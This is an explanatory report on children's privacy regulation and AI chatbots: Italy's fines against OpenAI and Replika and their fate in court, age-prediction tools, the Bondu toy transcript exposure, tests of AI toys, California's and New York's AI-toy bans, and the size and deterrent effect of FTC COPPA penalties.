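The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company's first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had begun as a free research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans discovered it and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that the GDPR's application depends on the company's decision to offer a service, not on the public's discovery of it. The regulator did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify training, and referred that question to Ireland's data protection authority. It also did not order OpenAI to delete a model, although the European Data Protection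 Board addressed the use of unlawfully trained models in a December 2024 opinion.

The Garante Privacy objected that OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English and that new users could not read it before entering their details. The policy mentioned improving services, but the Garante thought an ordinary person would not understand from this that OpenAI trained a model on their conversations. Amazon's current disclosure for children has the same weakness. People who had never used ChatGPT learned nothing from the policy about how OpenAI used their data. OpenAI responded that a pop-up warned users that its trainers might review conversations, and that it had published more than 170 posts and papers since 2016. The pop-up was a fair point where users were concerned, but few people whose data OpenAI had collected from the web would have read its papers.

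OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age checks, and that ChatGPT was not aimed at children. But its own terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17, and it relied on a contract with those users to provide the service. The Garante found that without age checks, OpenAI could not show that these contracts were valid. As with Replika, the Garante found no breach of Article 8, in this case because OpenAI relied on a contract rather than consent.

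The missing age checks also affected training. In setting the fine, the Garante noted that OpenAI had no filter for children's data and had therefore probably trained on some of it. OpenAI said that teenagers could opt out of training like anyone else, and that before training on conversations, it separated them from accounts and removed identifying details. These steps reduce the risk to a child, but a company cannot exclude children's conversations from training if it does not know which users are children.

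The three findings accounted for €9 million of the fine. Another €320,000 was for reporting the March 2023 bug to Ireland's regulator but not to Italy's. The remaining €5.68 million was for failing to run a publicity campaign as required. One of the nine conditions had required OpenAI to tell Italians about its training through radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI instead ran newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's approval. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign.

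### The court cancels the decision

According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, but the court considered only the first, which was that Italy no longer had the power to decide the case.

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator formally recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024. By then, Italy's regulator, the Garante, had brought its charges. It argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and had sent Ireland only those that were continuing.

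Judge Damiana Colla rejected this distinction on 18 March 2026. Relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante made its decision more than eight months too late. The judge added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the violations before knowing which regulator could hear the case.

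None of the findings is still binding, and OpenAI does not have to pay the fine or run the campaign. But the court did not clear the company. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) called the findings "difficult to contest on the merits". Ireland's regulator could still examine the same questions, but does not appear to have announced a decision on them.

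The ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to open an office in another EU country before the regulator finishes. OpenAI created its subsidiary six days before the block, so it was not simply trying to escape Italy. The ruling may not help Luka much. Luka claimed to have a base in the Netherlands, but the Garante said Luka provided no company name, address or documents. Unless Luka can prove it had a base there by April 2025, its fine should not be overturned for the same reason.

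### Why the blocks worked faster than the fines

| Step | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| Conditions for suspending it | 22 June 2023 | 11 April 2023 |
| Formal charges | 27 February 2024 | 26 January 2024 |
| Decision to fine | 10 April 2025 | 2 November 2024 |
| Appeal | Pending in May 2025; no ruling appears to have followed | Court cancelled the decision on 18 March 2026 |

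To issue an emergency order, the Garante needed only grounds to think that a company might be breaking the law and putting people at risk. Its president issued both orders alone. To fine a company, it had to bring charges, consider any defence, prove the violations and justify the amount. In March 2025, OpenAI persuaded the court to suspend its fine in return for a financial guarantee, so it could keep operating as before while it appealed. After the emergency order, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until OpenAI satisfied the regulator.

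The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary credits the 2023 block with prompting quick changes to ChatGPT, even though the fine did not last. It also notes that Italy's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, remained in force. But Replika's flaws in 2025 show that a regulator has to test a company's changes after lifting a block.

The main objection to a block is that it cuts off adults along with children, and ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. The Garante could have left the service running and set a short deadline for an age gate, which OpenAI added within 17 days of receiving the conditions. But without the block, OpenAI might have moved more slowly, and it would have continued to collect conversations for training. The case for blocking Replika was stronger because the chatbot gave sexual replies to users who could be children, even after they said they were underage.

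OpenAI itself called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). But the GDPR measures fines against worldwide turnover, and €15 million was about 1.6% of OpenAI's in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary also questioned whether the fine was proportionate, because Italy had fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI only slightly more, €20 million, in a case about mass surveillance.

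Italy can probably use emergency powers against OpenAI despite the company's Irish base, because the Rome court acknowledged the GDPR's exception for urgent cases. These measures can last only three months, so Italy could demand quick changes but would depend on Ireland for a lasting order.

### From selfies to age prediction

OpenAI hired Yoti, an age-verification company, to meet Italy's demand for a stronger age check. In November 2023, it described three options for Italian users: a selfie that software uses to estimate age, a scan of an identity document, or a temporary charge of £0.30 to a credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed, and said it deleted selfies immediately. The FTC now tolerates such checks without a parent's consent, on certain conditions.

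OpenAI said Yoti's software, which estimates age from a selfie, has an error of 1.79 years, presumably on average. A 12-year-old could therefore easily pass as 13. Yoti could admit only people who look at least 16, but many 14-year-olds would then need to show a document or a credit card, and few of them have a credit card.

Since January 2026, ChatGPT has used software to predict which users are under 18, so it does not have to ask everyone for a selfie. The software can also keep checking after sign-up, which makes it harder to defeat with a single false birth date.

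A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well such software works. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of them under 18, and the software classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would identify 90,000 children and miss 10,000. It would also misclassify 90,000 adults as children, so half of the accounts it flagged would belong to adults. Those adults would need another way to prove their age, which could again mean a selfie or an identity document.

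In 2023, the Garante asked OpenAI to bar children under 13 from ChatGPT and to admit older teenagers only with a parent's agreement. Even a perfect under-18 label would not fully meet these demands, because it doesn't show whether a user is under 13 or whether a parent has agreed.

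## AI toys in 2026: exposed conversations and a sales ban

Unlike OpenAI, which has to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is a child, the maker of a talking bear for three-year-olds knows its users are children, so COPPA applies to it from the first conversation. Yet in January 2026, two researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read children's conversations with a toy made by Bondu, a San Francisco company. By the end of November, California and New York had passed laws that will temporarily ban the sale of many AI toys.

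### Where a child's words go

*SB 867* (2026), an analysis for California's lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Mattel's Hello Barbie, an internet-connected talking doll that went on sale in 2015. A child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and software on a server looked for the best reply among thousands of scripted lines. Today's AI toys use a language model, which writes a new reply each time. They can answer almost any question, but their makers cannot read every possible answer in advance. Few toymakers could build such a model, so they usually pay to use one from a company such as OpenAI or Google.

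Suppose a five-year-old tells the bear, "My brother Sam broke my rocket." A typical toy would handle the sentence like this:

| Step | What happens | Who holds the child's words |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The bear records the sentence and sends it over the internet, sometimes through a parent's phone | The toymaker, on its own servers or a cloud company's |
| Speech recognition | Software turns the recording into text | The toymaker or a speech company it hires |
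| Language model | A model writes a reply, and other software turns the reply into speech | The company that runs the model, at least while it writes the reply |
| Memory | Software saves facts for later, such as Sam's name | Usually the toymaker |
| Parent's dashboard | A parent reads the conversation in an app or on a website | The toymaker, which keeps a readable transcript |

Memory also means the model company receives more data. A language model does not normally retain earlier conversations, so the toymaker's software sends it the saved facts again with each new question. If the girl asks about dinosaurs a week later, the model company may also receive her name, her age and the story about Sam. How long the company keeps these facts depends largely on its terms with the toymaker. The toymaker needs a parent's separate consent if the company wants to train its own model on them.

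Parents can see very little of what happens to a toy's recordings. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, says the recordings probably reach both the toymaker and the AI company, and perhaps other companies.

The model company may in turn know little about the toy. In March 2026, PIRG identified more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG's researchers also built chatbots for a teddy bear in 15 minutes, and found that major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A company that asks so little can supply a toy for three-year-olds without knowing it, and this ignorance may protect it under COPPA's actual knowledge test.

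### The Bondu transcripts

Bondu sells a soft toy for children aged three to nine. On 10 January 2026, the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis opened one of its web portals and signed in with a Gmail account. Within minutes, they could read more than 50,000 transcripts, covering nearly every conversation children had had with the toy. The records also included children's names and birth dates, family members' names, and each child's likes and dislikes. Senator Maggie Hassan gave these details, most of them from a WIRED report, in a letter to Bondu (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

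The portal apparently checked who visitors were but not whether they worked for Bondu. Bondu had advertised encryption and "secure authentication", but encryption doesn't protect against this mistake because a website decrypts the data for anyone it lets in. The hacker who broke into VTech's systems, by contrast, had to find working passwords first.

Hassan warned that identity thieves target children because the victims may not notice until adulthood. For a five-year-old, the list of likes and dislikes may be the more immediate danger. A toy remembers details such as her brother's name and her favourite snack to seem friendly, but a stranger who knows them can pass for a family friend. One expert told WIRED that such information could help someone lure a child.

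Bondu quickly shut down the portal and said it had found no sign of misuse by anyone except the researchers, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. This is reassuring only if Bondu kept good records of who signed in. Hassan asked Bondu how it knew.

She sent her letter on 3 February, with ten questions and a deadline of 23 February. Several went well beyond the leak:

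- How long does Bondu keep transcripts, why, and do other companies hold copies?
- How many employees can read them?
- Did Bondu use AI tools to program the portal, and how did it look for security flaws?
- How does it confirm that the adult using the app is the child's parent?
- Can adults who used the toy as children have their data deleted?
- What protection does it give a child who plays with someone else's toy?

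The last question concerns a gap in parental consent. A girl's parents may have agreed to the recordings, but a visiting friend's parents may not even know the toy has a microphone. Bondu does not appear to have published its answers.

Hassan also asked whether Bondu monitors conversations for signs that someone is abusing a child. Such monitoring is reasonable to want in a toy that children confide in, but it requires software or staff to examine what children say and gives the company a reason to keep transcripts. If a toymaker deleted every conversation immediately, it would have no transcripts to leak, but it also couldn't give them to the police as evidence of abuse.

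According to Bondu's website, only "authorized core team members" who needed personal data could access it. Thacker wrote that everyone on the team had access because they all shared customer support work. Both statements could be true of a small company, though most parents would probably have expected stricter limits. The FTC could examine whether the promise was deceptive, as it did with VTech's claim about encryption.

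### What tests of the toys found

PIRG tested seven AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, its annual toy safety report. Two of them, Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's Kamomo robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The Kamomo also unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in its "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims prevents new photos.

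A toy that listens all the time does not necessarily record or send everything it hears. A smart speaker also listens constantly, but is supposed to start recording only when it detects its wake word. Without a wake word or a button, a toy is more likely to pick up a parent's phone call or an argument in the next room. Hello Barbie's belt-buckle button was a better design in this respect. The photos are harder to excuse, because the toy did not follow the choice a parent made by turning on Minor Mode. Amazon similarly kept transcripts after customers had deleted the recordings.

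Amir (June 2026) reported in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* that some of the phone apps that come with AI toys also track users and collect personal data, and that smart toys may have more permissions than they should. Apitor's app was an earlier example of the problems an unnecessarily broad permission can cause.

Miko, which makes a robot for children aged 5 to 10, shows how hard it is for parents to judge a toy's privacy. Its Miko 3 has optional face recognition. In 2025, the company warned customers that it "may share some data with third-party game developers and advertising partners", The National (2025) reported. Under the amended COPPA Rule, Miko now needs a parent's separate consent to share data with those advertising partners. Miko also has a certificate from the industry scheme kidSAFE. COPPA allows sharing if parents agree to it, so such a certificate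 does not guarantee that the data stays with Miko, though a parent could easily think it does.

PIRG did find improvements in the Miko 3. The robot was less likely than before to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could turn its chatbot off completely. But Common Sense Media tested the Miko 3, Bondu's toy and a third called Grem, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) was far more critical. In mid-January, about two weeks before WIRED reported the Bondu exposure, it rated the risk of AI toys in general "unacceptable".

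The toys' answers caused most of the public alarm. Daily Voice reported that the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers and told them where to find knives. Their safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three, and it had already failed PIRG's tests in 2025. FoloToy's Kumma bear also failed that year, but in 2026 it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, so toymakers can fix at least some of these faults. COPPA does little to address them because it governs what companies collect from children, not what toys tell them.

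### Shops withdraw the toys

In November 2026, NBC News tested a plush cat called the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which described historical atrocities in graphic detail. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Walmart, Target and Macy's had agreed to remove it from their online stores, but Amazon was still selling it. A few days later, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the products criticised in a watchdog report.

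On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon first responded that it required sellers to follow the law. By 2 December, it had removed most AI chatbot toys aimed at children, according to a Fairplay announcement reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon now says that brands need its approval to sell AI toys and that the toys must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how this approval would work and that eBay had not yet taken the same step.

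Amazon acted within about two weeks of PIRG's report, faster than any regulator could have finished a case. But it did not visibly separate good toys from bad ones. It removed Miko's products, although Miko says PIRG found its safety filters the most consistent of those tested. The withdrawal also doesn't stop toys that families already own from recording. The groups had asked the shops to warn these families and offer them refunds.

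### What California banned

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. It bans making, selling, holding for sale or offering to shops any toy that includes a "companion chatbot". The ban runs from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031. Families may keep toys they already have, whereas the German law used against Cayla prohibited owning the doll.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets for children under 16 to play with. Because the definition covers marketing, it should help against sellers who promote a bear for three-year-olds but list its age range as 16 to 18. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

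These definitions leave out a good deal:

- chatbot apps on a phone or tablet, which are not physical toys;
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game;
- smart speakers that act as voice assistants, if they do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response;
- probably, toys that answer single questions and remember nothing.

The last gap could improve privacy by accident, because if the bear's maker removed the toy's memory to escape the ban, the company would no longer need to store the story about Sam. Amazon's speakers for children probably qualify for the speaker exception, although the more conversational Alexa+ makes this less certain.

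The ban does not limit how long toymakers can keep transcripts from toys they sold before 2027, or require them to secure those transcripts. It contains no rules about data at all, so families who own these toys must still rely on COPPA.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. COPPA gives parents no such right. However, plaintiffs would have to prove an actual injury, and collecting from a small seller in Shenzhen would be as hard as collecting from Apitor. A large American retailer is a much easier target for a lawsuit.

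New York followed on 24 November, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It takes effect on 22 February 2027. Each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). Both states' bans begin after the Christmas shopping season, so the shops that withdrew toys had more effect on what was on sale in December.

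### The case for a pause, and against it

The Senate passed SB 867 unanimously and the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Padilla, who wrote the bill, said the moratorium would give the state time to apply its toy-safety standards to AI.

Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that companion chatbots use memory and persuasion to build relationships with children who cannot yet tell a person from a machine. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics added that children learn social skills from people and through imaginative play, and may come to depend on a toy that imitates affection. Much of the evidence they cited concerned teenagers' use of chatbots or younger children's use of voice assistants, because AI toys are too new for long-term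 studies. The bill's supporters say toymakers should show their products are safe before children use them. That is a fair rule for a three-year-old's toy, but a four-year sales ban will not by itself produce the missing studies, and it leaves California researchers with fewer families to study.

The Civil Justice Association of California opposed the bill, arguing that it defined toys too broadly and lacked clear, objective standards, which would invite lawsuits. The association was criticising an earlier version that covered products for anyone under 18. Lawmakers then lowered the age to 16 and limited the ban to physical products, which answers part of the complaint. They did not add the protection the California Retailers Association wanted for shops that unknowingly break the law.

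The ban will also cover some educational products. The law has no exception for educational technology, although the pediatricians said that the ban does not prohibit it. Miko calls its robot educational but also markets it as a companion, so California will probably ban it however well it teaches. The switch that turns off the robot's chatbot may not exempt it, because the law covers any toy that "includes" one. A toy that only corrects a child's pronunciation should remain legal.

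The more serious weakness of SB 867 is that it neither sets a test that a toy could pass to return to sale nor requires an agency to write one. Unless lawmakers act before then, a toy that is illegal in December 2030 will become legal in January 2031 with the same microphone, memory and filters. Lawmakers could instead have allowed toys back on sale once an independent laboratory had tested their filters and security. Without such a test, a toymaker gets no benefit in California from spending money on better privacy during the ban.

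### What the FTC has done

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers, and sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which, as Alston & Bird explain, lets it study a company's business or a whole industry. The companies must answer, but the orders are not accusations of breaking the law. None of the seven is mainly a toymaker, though OpenAI's answers could be relevant to the toys that run on its models. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

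The FTC announced its case against Apitor the same month, but that case did not involve conversations. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026), senators urged the agency to investigate makers of AI toys under COPPA and to seek preliminary injunctions against deceptive marketing. Such an injunction would suit a fast-moving market because a court can stop the marketing while the case continues.

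By early December, the FTC had apparently not announced a case against any maker of AI chatbot toys. Bondu would be an obvious candidate because it knew its users were children, and the COPPA Rule already required reasonable security in January 2026, before the amendments took full effect. But FTC investigations are usually private, and the agency took 26 months to announce a settlement after the VTech breach, so its silence 11 months after the Bondu discovery does not mean it has decided against a case.

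## What penalties and orders have changed

By early December 2026, the FTC had apparently brought no case against a maker of AI chatbot toys. Its earlier cases and those in Europe are the best guide to what such a case would achieve. The table gives the number of years from the earliest known conduct to the settlement or decision. VTech's count starts with the breach, and YouTube's with the 2013 rule change on cookies.

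| Case | Main violation | Years from conduct to outcome | Penalty and payment | Data deletion | Model deletion | Continuing supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTech, US, 2018 | Poor notice, consent and security | 2 | $650,000, paid | None specified | No | Independent assessments for 20 years |
| Musical.ly, US, 2019 | No parental consent | Up to 5 | $5.7m | Children's data, unless parents consented | No | Reports and records until 2029 |
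| YouTube, US, 2019 | Tracking viewers of children's channels | Up to 6 | $170m | None announced | No | Labelling system, yearly staff training |
| Kurbo, US, 2022 | No valid consent, indefinite retention | 8 | $1.5m | Old data, unless parents consented | Yes | One-year limit on keeping unused data |
| Edmodo, US, 2023 | Leaving consent to teachers | At least 3 | $6m, suspended | On a published schedule | Yes | Limits on relying on schools |
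| Alexa, US, 2023 | Keeping recordings indefinitely | 5 | $25m, paid | Unused profiles, and on request | No | Deletion records for 10 years |
| Disney, US, 2025 | Wrong labels on children's videos | 5 | $10m | None announced | No | Video reviews for 10 years |
| Apitor, US, 2025 | Letting another company collect locations | Start not announced | $500,000, suspended | Android users' data, unless parents consented | No | Reports and records for 10 years |
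| TikTok, US, 2026 | No parental consent, breaking the 2019 decree | 7 | $400m agreed, last $100m not due | None announced | No | No new duties, but the 2019 decree continues |
| Instagram, Ireland, 2022 | Public accounts and contact details | 6 | €405m, unpaid | None announced | No | Three months to comply |
| TikTok, Ireland, 2023 | Public accounts, unfair design | 3 | €345m, unpaid | None announced | No | Three months to comply |
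| ChatGPT, Italy, 2024 | No legal ground for training, no age checks | 2 | €15m, cancelled | None announced | No | Publicity campaign, cancelled |
| Replika, Italy, 2025 | No legal ground for data use, no age checks | 2 | €5m, under appeal | None announced | No | 30 days to fix age checks |

The two Irish fines must still be unpaid, because each is far larger than the total that companies had paid Ireland's regulator by September 2026.

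Seven of the 13 cases took about five years or more, long enough for a child who was eight at the start to turn 13 and lose COPPA's protection. But several companies changed their products much earlier. Instagram began offering new users a private account six months after Ireland opened its inquiry. Kurbo kept serving children who had corrected their birth dates until FTC staff contacted it, and Edmodo left the American market during the FTC's investigation. Timing alone doesn't prove that a regulator caused a change, and Edmodo may have had commercial reasons to leave. Still, the start of an investigation may often matter more than the penalty that follows years later.

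### What each child's data cost

Amazon's $25 million, divided by about 800,000 children's Alexa profiles, comes to about $31 per child. The same calculation gives very different results elsewhere:

- VTech: $650,000 ÷ 638,000 Kid Connect accounts = $1.02. Divided among all of the nearly 3 million children registered with Learning Lodge, it is 22 cents.
- Kurbo: $1.5 million ÷ 18,600 users known to be under 13 = $81.
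- TikTok in the United States: the FTC has spoken only of "millions of children". The $300 million due immediately would be $150 each for two million children, or $30 each for ten million.
- Edmodo and Apitor: nothing, because the government suspended both penalties.

These amounts do not match the seriousness of the harm. VTech let a hacker access children's photos and home addresses, yet it paid about a thirtieth as much per child as Amazon, which kept recordings too long.

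The penalties are also small next to the companies' revenue. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Blast 'Paltry' $170 Million Penalty for Google's Violations of Child Privacy* (2019), Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy objected that Google had earned nearly $137 billion in 2018. The YouTube penalty equaled about 11 hours of that revenue. WW's penalty also equaled about 11 hours of revenue, based on roughly $1.2 billion in 2021. Amazon's equaled about 26 minutes, based on its 2022 revenue of roughly $514 billion rather than the government's lower figure. Disney's equaled about an hour, based on annual revenue of roughly $91 billion. TikTok's $300 million equals a little over three days, if Fairplay's figure of $33 billion a year is right. OpenAI's fine in Italy would have equaled nearly six days, but the court cancelled it.

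Comparing a penalty with revenue can mislead, because most of Amazon's revenue has nothing to do with Alexa. A better comparison is with what the company gained by breaking the law, but in the YouTube case the FTC's commissioners disagreed about whether the penalty exceeded those gains. Joe Simons, then the chairman, and Christine Wilson defended the settlement in a joint statement, saying that a penalty should exceed the company's gains and that this one did. Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement because he thought Google would still profit, and he added that the FTC "brings down the hammer on small firms" while large ones get off more easily. Noah Phillips sided with the majority but wrote separately about how to calculate penalties in privacy cases, where harm is often hard to quantify.

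The later cases support Chopra's argument only in part. Edmodo and Apitor were much smaller than Google and paid nothing. But Edmodo, unlike Google, had to destroy any model it had built with unauthorised data.

### Why no company pays the maximum

The theoretical maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which could be a child, a video or a day. In 2019, the FTC told YouTube channel owners that they could face up to $42,530 for each wrongly labelled video, according to *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study of the YouTube settlement's effects. At the 2025 rate of $53,088, the 300 or so Disney videos that YouTube relabelled would carry a maximum of about $16 million, not far above Disney's $10 million penalty.

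Counting each view as a possible violation makes the maximum penalty absurdly large. Ferguson (2025) noted in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Disney's videos drew more than a billion American views in three months of 2020. If one view in a thousand had broken the Rule, the maximum would have been about $53 billion. The 2024 suit against TikTok raised the same problem. The FTC's announcement, reprinted in Westwood Minute's *Public Notices and Press Releases*, gives a limit of $51,744 per violation, per day. With one violation for each of a million children, the limit would be almost $52 billion for a single day, well above TikTok's annual revenue.

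A judge would be very unlikely to impose such a sum. The *Federal Trade Commission Act* requires courts to consider the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, and the effect on its business. The government would also have to prove the violations. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, FTC officials stressed that in court they would have had to show Google knew that each YouTube channel was for children. A trial over thousands of channels could last years and end in defeat, so both sides have good reason to settle for much less.

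Even a trial may not produce a ruling on the penalty amount. Meta was on trial over COPPA and state-law claims in August 2026, according to Ortutay of the Associated Press, but the states and Meta have since asked the court to approve a settlement.

### What release from supervision was worth

The FTC's chairman considered Disney's ten-year duty to review videos "even more important" than the $10 million in its settlement. TikTok's settlement suggests that companies also take supervision seriously, since TikTok agreed to pay $100 million of it, about 17 times the original penalty, only if the Musical.ly decree ended. Constantin says this could mean either that the government negotiated an extra $100 million if it could deliver release from the decree, or that the release was worth that much to TikTok.

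The decree gives the government unusual access. According to Rijo, the government can demand further reports under penalty of perjury, gather evidence without asking the court again, and contact TikTok's employees directly. When the parties announced the settlement, the duty to create records had about 31 months left, so the price works out to roughly $3.2 million a month. Keeping records probably costs TikTok far less than that, so most of the value probably lay in escaping the risk of punishment for contempt.

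The $100 million is an imperfect market price, though, because the two sides negotiated the whole settlement together and the government may have wanted to announce a larger total. TikTok may also have cared about how being under a court order affected its reputation.

MLex (2026) reported that TikTok had earlier offered to change its behaviour towards young users, but the Biden administration rejected the offer and sought more. MLex could not confirm what TikTok had offered. If the report is right, the government held out for a stronger order and ended up with money but no new protections.

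### YouTube after the settlement

Outsiders could measure the effects of YouTube's order. Johnson and colleagues collected data on 1.8 million videos from 5,066 of the most popular American channels between July 2018 and December 2020. They compared children's channels with other channels before and after January 2020, when YouTube switched off personalised ads and features such as playlists and notifications for children's videos. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change at the other channels to estimate what would have happened to the children's channels without the settlement.

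The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* found that children's channels produced 18% less content as a result, and their views fell 20%. The share of original content fell 9%, and manual captioning fell 28%. The declines were largest for small channels. The earlier working paper found no significant change in views for the largest quarter of channels, perhaps because viewers could still find famous channels without recommendations.

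Lost ad revenue probably explains much of the decline. Some creators who had tried switching off personalised ads saw their ad prices fall by 60% to 90%. But YouTube removed personalised ads and the other features at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Johnson and colleagues also note that YouTube may have removed more than COPPA required, in which case the law did not cause all of the damage. The pandemic, which began soon after the change, could also have affected children's channels differently from others.

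Channels that made videos for both children and general audiences cut the children's share by 36%. Some may have changed their labels more than their videos, since Disney's case shows that labels can be wrong, though YouTube uses software to look for children's videos that lack the label.

Johnson and colleagues cite Kircher and Foerderer's study of 1,676 educational channels, which found a similar fall in supply, and evidence that developers of children's apps invested less and raised prices after a 2019 ban on targeted advertising. By contrast, a study of websites under the GDPR found no effect on content, possibly because many European sites had made only small, temporary changes. The losses on YouTube are therefore partly a sign that the company actually changed its service.

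These figures measure what creators and viewers lost. The benefit to children when advertisers stop tracking them is much harder to measure, and a parent might accept 18% fewer videos in exchange for it.

### Services that would rather not know

YouTube could have asked parents for permission to keep personalising ads. Free services seldom do this because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, verifying a parent is difficult and rarely worth the cost. In practice, COPPA therefore works as a ban on personalised advertising in free services for children. Paid services can get consent more easily, because a parent's card payment can provide it.

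Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many parents complete a consent request. Companies can see how many give up but have little reason to disclose the number. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment, used six versions of a privacy-policy page for a children's learning site called KidsZone, and a quiz that included questions on when the site needs a parent's consent. Such a quiz can show whether people understand a policy, but not how many parents would abandon the consent process at home.

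The FTC may have better evidence in Apitor's sworn count of how parents responded when the company asked to keep their children's data. Parents asked long after buying a toy may respond less often than new customers, but publishing the count would still give other companies and regulators a real figure.

A company that asks for parental consent loses young users if many parents give up. It can instead set a minimum age of 13 and avoid finding out who ignores it, as the government accused TikTok of doing. It can also leave a market, as Imgur did in Britain. Excluding children protects their data only if they stay away. Those who get in with a false birth date usually face more tracking than they would in a children's version.

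A good children's version of a service would give children less reason to lie about their age. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025), an audit of TikTok's service for under-13s, drew on COPPA's factors, such as animated characters and child-oriented activities, to describe what a children's service should look like. If Kids Mode mostly offers videos that children do not enjoy, they have a reason to claim to be older, and stricter consent rules will not remove that reason.

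### Do the penalties deter?

Commentators have disagreed since the YouTube case about whether penalties change how companies behave. *A $170 Million Joke*, a 2019 commentary in Fortune, argued that YouTube's penalty would change nothing, while lawyers at the firm Duane Morris said that TikTok's $400 million penalty "sends a powerful message" to companies. The forecast about YouTube was wrong in one important respect, since YouTube switched off personalised ads on children's videos worldwide. But the order also required changes to the service, so this does not show that the penalty alone would have worked.

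The record since then supports the sceptics' view. TikTok allegedly broke the law again while under the Musical.ly decree, and Disney mislabelled videos after YouTube's settlement had made the rules clear. These examples are biased, however, because a company that obeyed the law after reading about YouTube would not appear in a list of cases.

Tests of whole markets avoid that bias. In 2018, Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free children's apps for Android and recorded what data they sent. Most appeared to be breaking COPPA, mainly through SDKs, and 19% collected personal data through SDKs whose own terms banned their use in children's apps. The threat of a penalty had not produced general compliance two decades after Congress passed COPPA. The test predates the YouTube settlement, so it cannot show whether later cases improved compliance, but some apps for AI toys were still tracking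 users in 2026.

Cases are probably too rare for penalties of this size to deter companies. Suppose a company gains $1 million by using children's data unlawfully and has a one-in-ten chance of facing a case. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make obeying the law cheaper. The real chance may be much lower. The Future of Privacy Forum observed in 2022 that the FTC usually brought only a few COPPA cases a year. Five cases a year among the roughly 6,140 operators would give each an average annual chance of about 1 in 1,200. A large platform faces a much higher risk than this average and also has to consider legal costs, bad publicity and years of supervision, so it has more reason to comply than an obscure toymaker.

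The FTC can act more quickly against small companies by sending warning letters. Simons and Wilson wrote that it had sent letters about foreign companies' apps, with copies to related American businesses, and that app stores had removed the apps until the companies complied. Sending a copy to a platform can also help the FTC prove later that the platform knew it was hosting a children's service. Losing its app listing would probably worry a company like Apitor more than a penalty would.

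## Training models on children's conversations: which rules still work

Most of the orders in these cases came years after the company had collected the data. By then, a child's words may have gone from a log into a training set, from there into a model, and from that model into a smaller one. Consent, deletion and retention limits work much better while the words are still in a log than after models have been trained on them.

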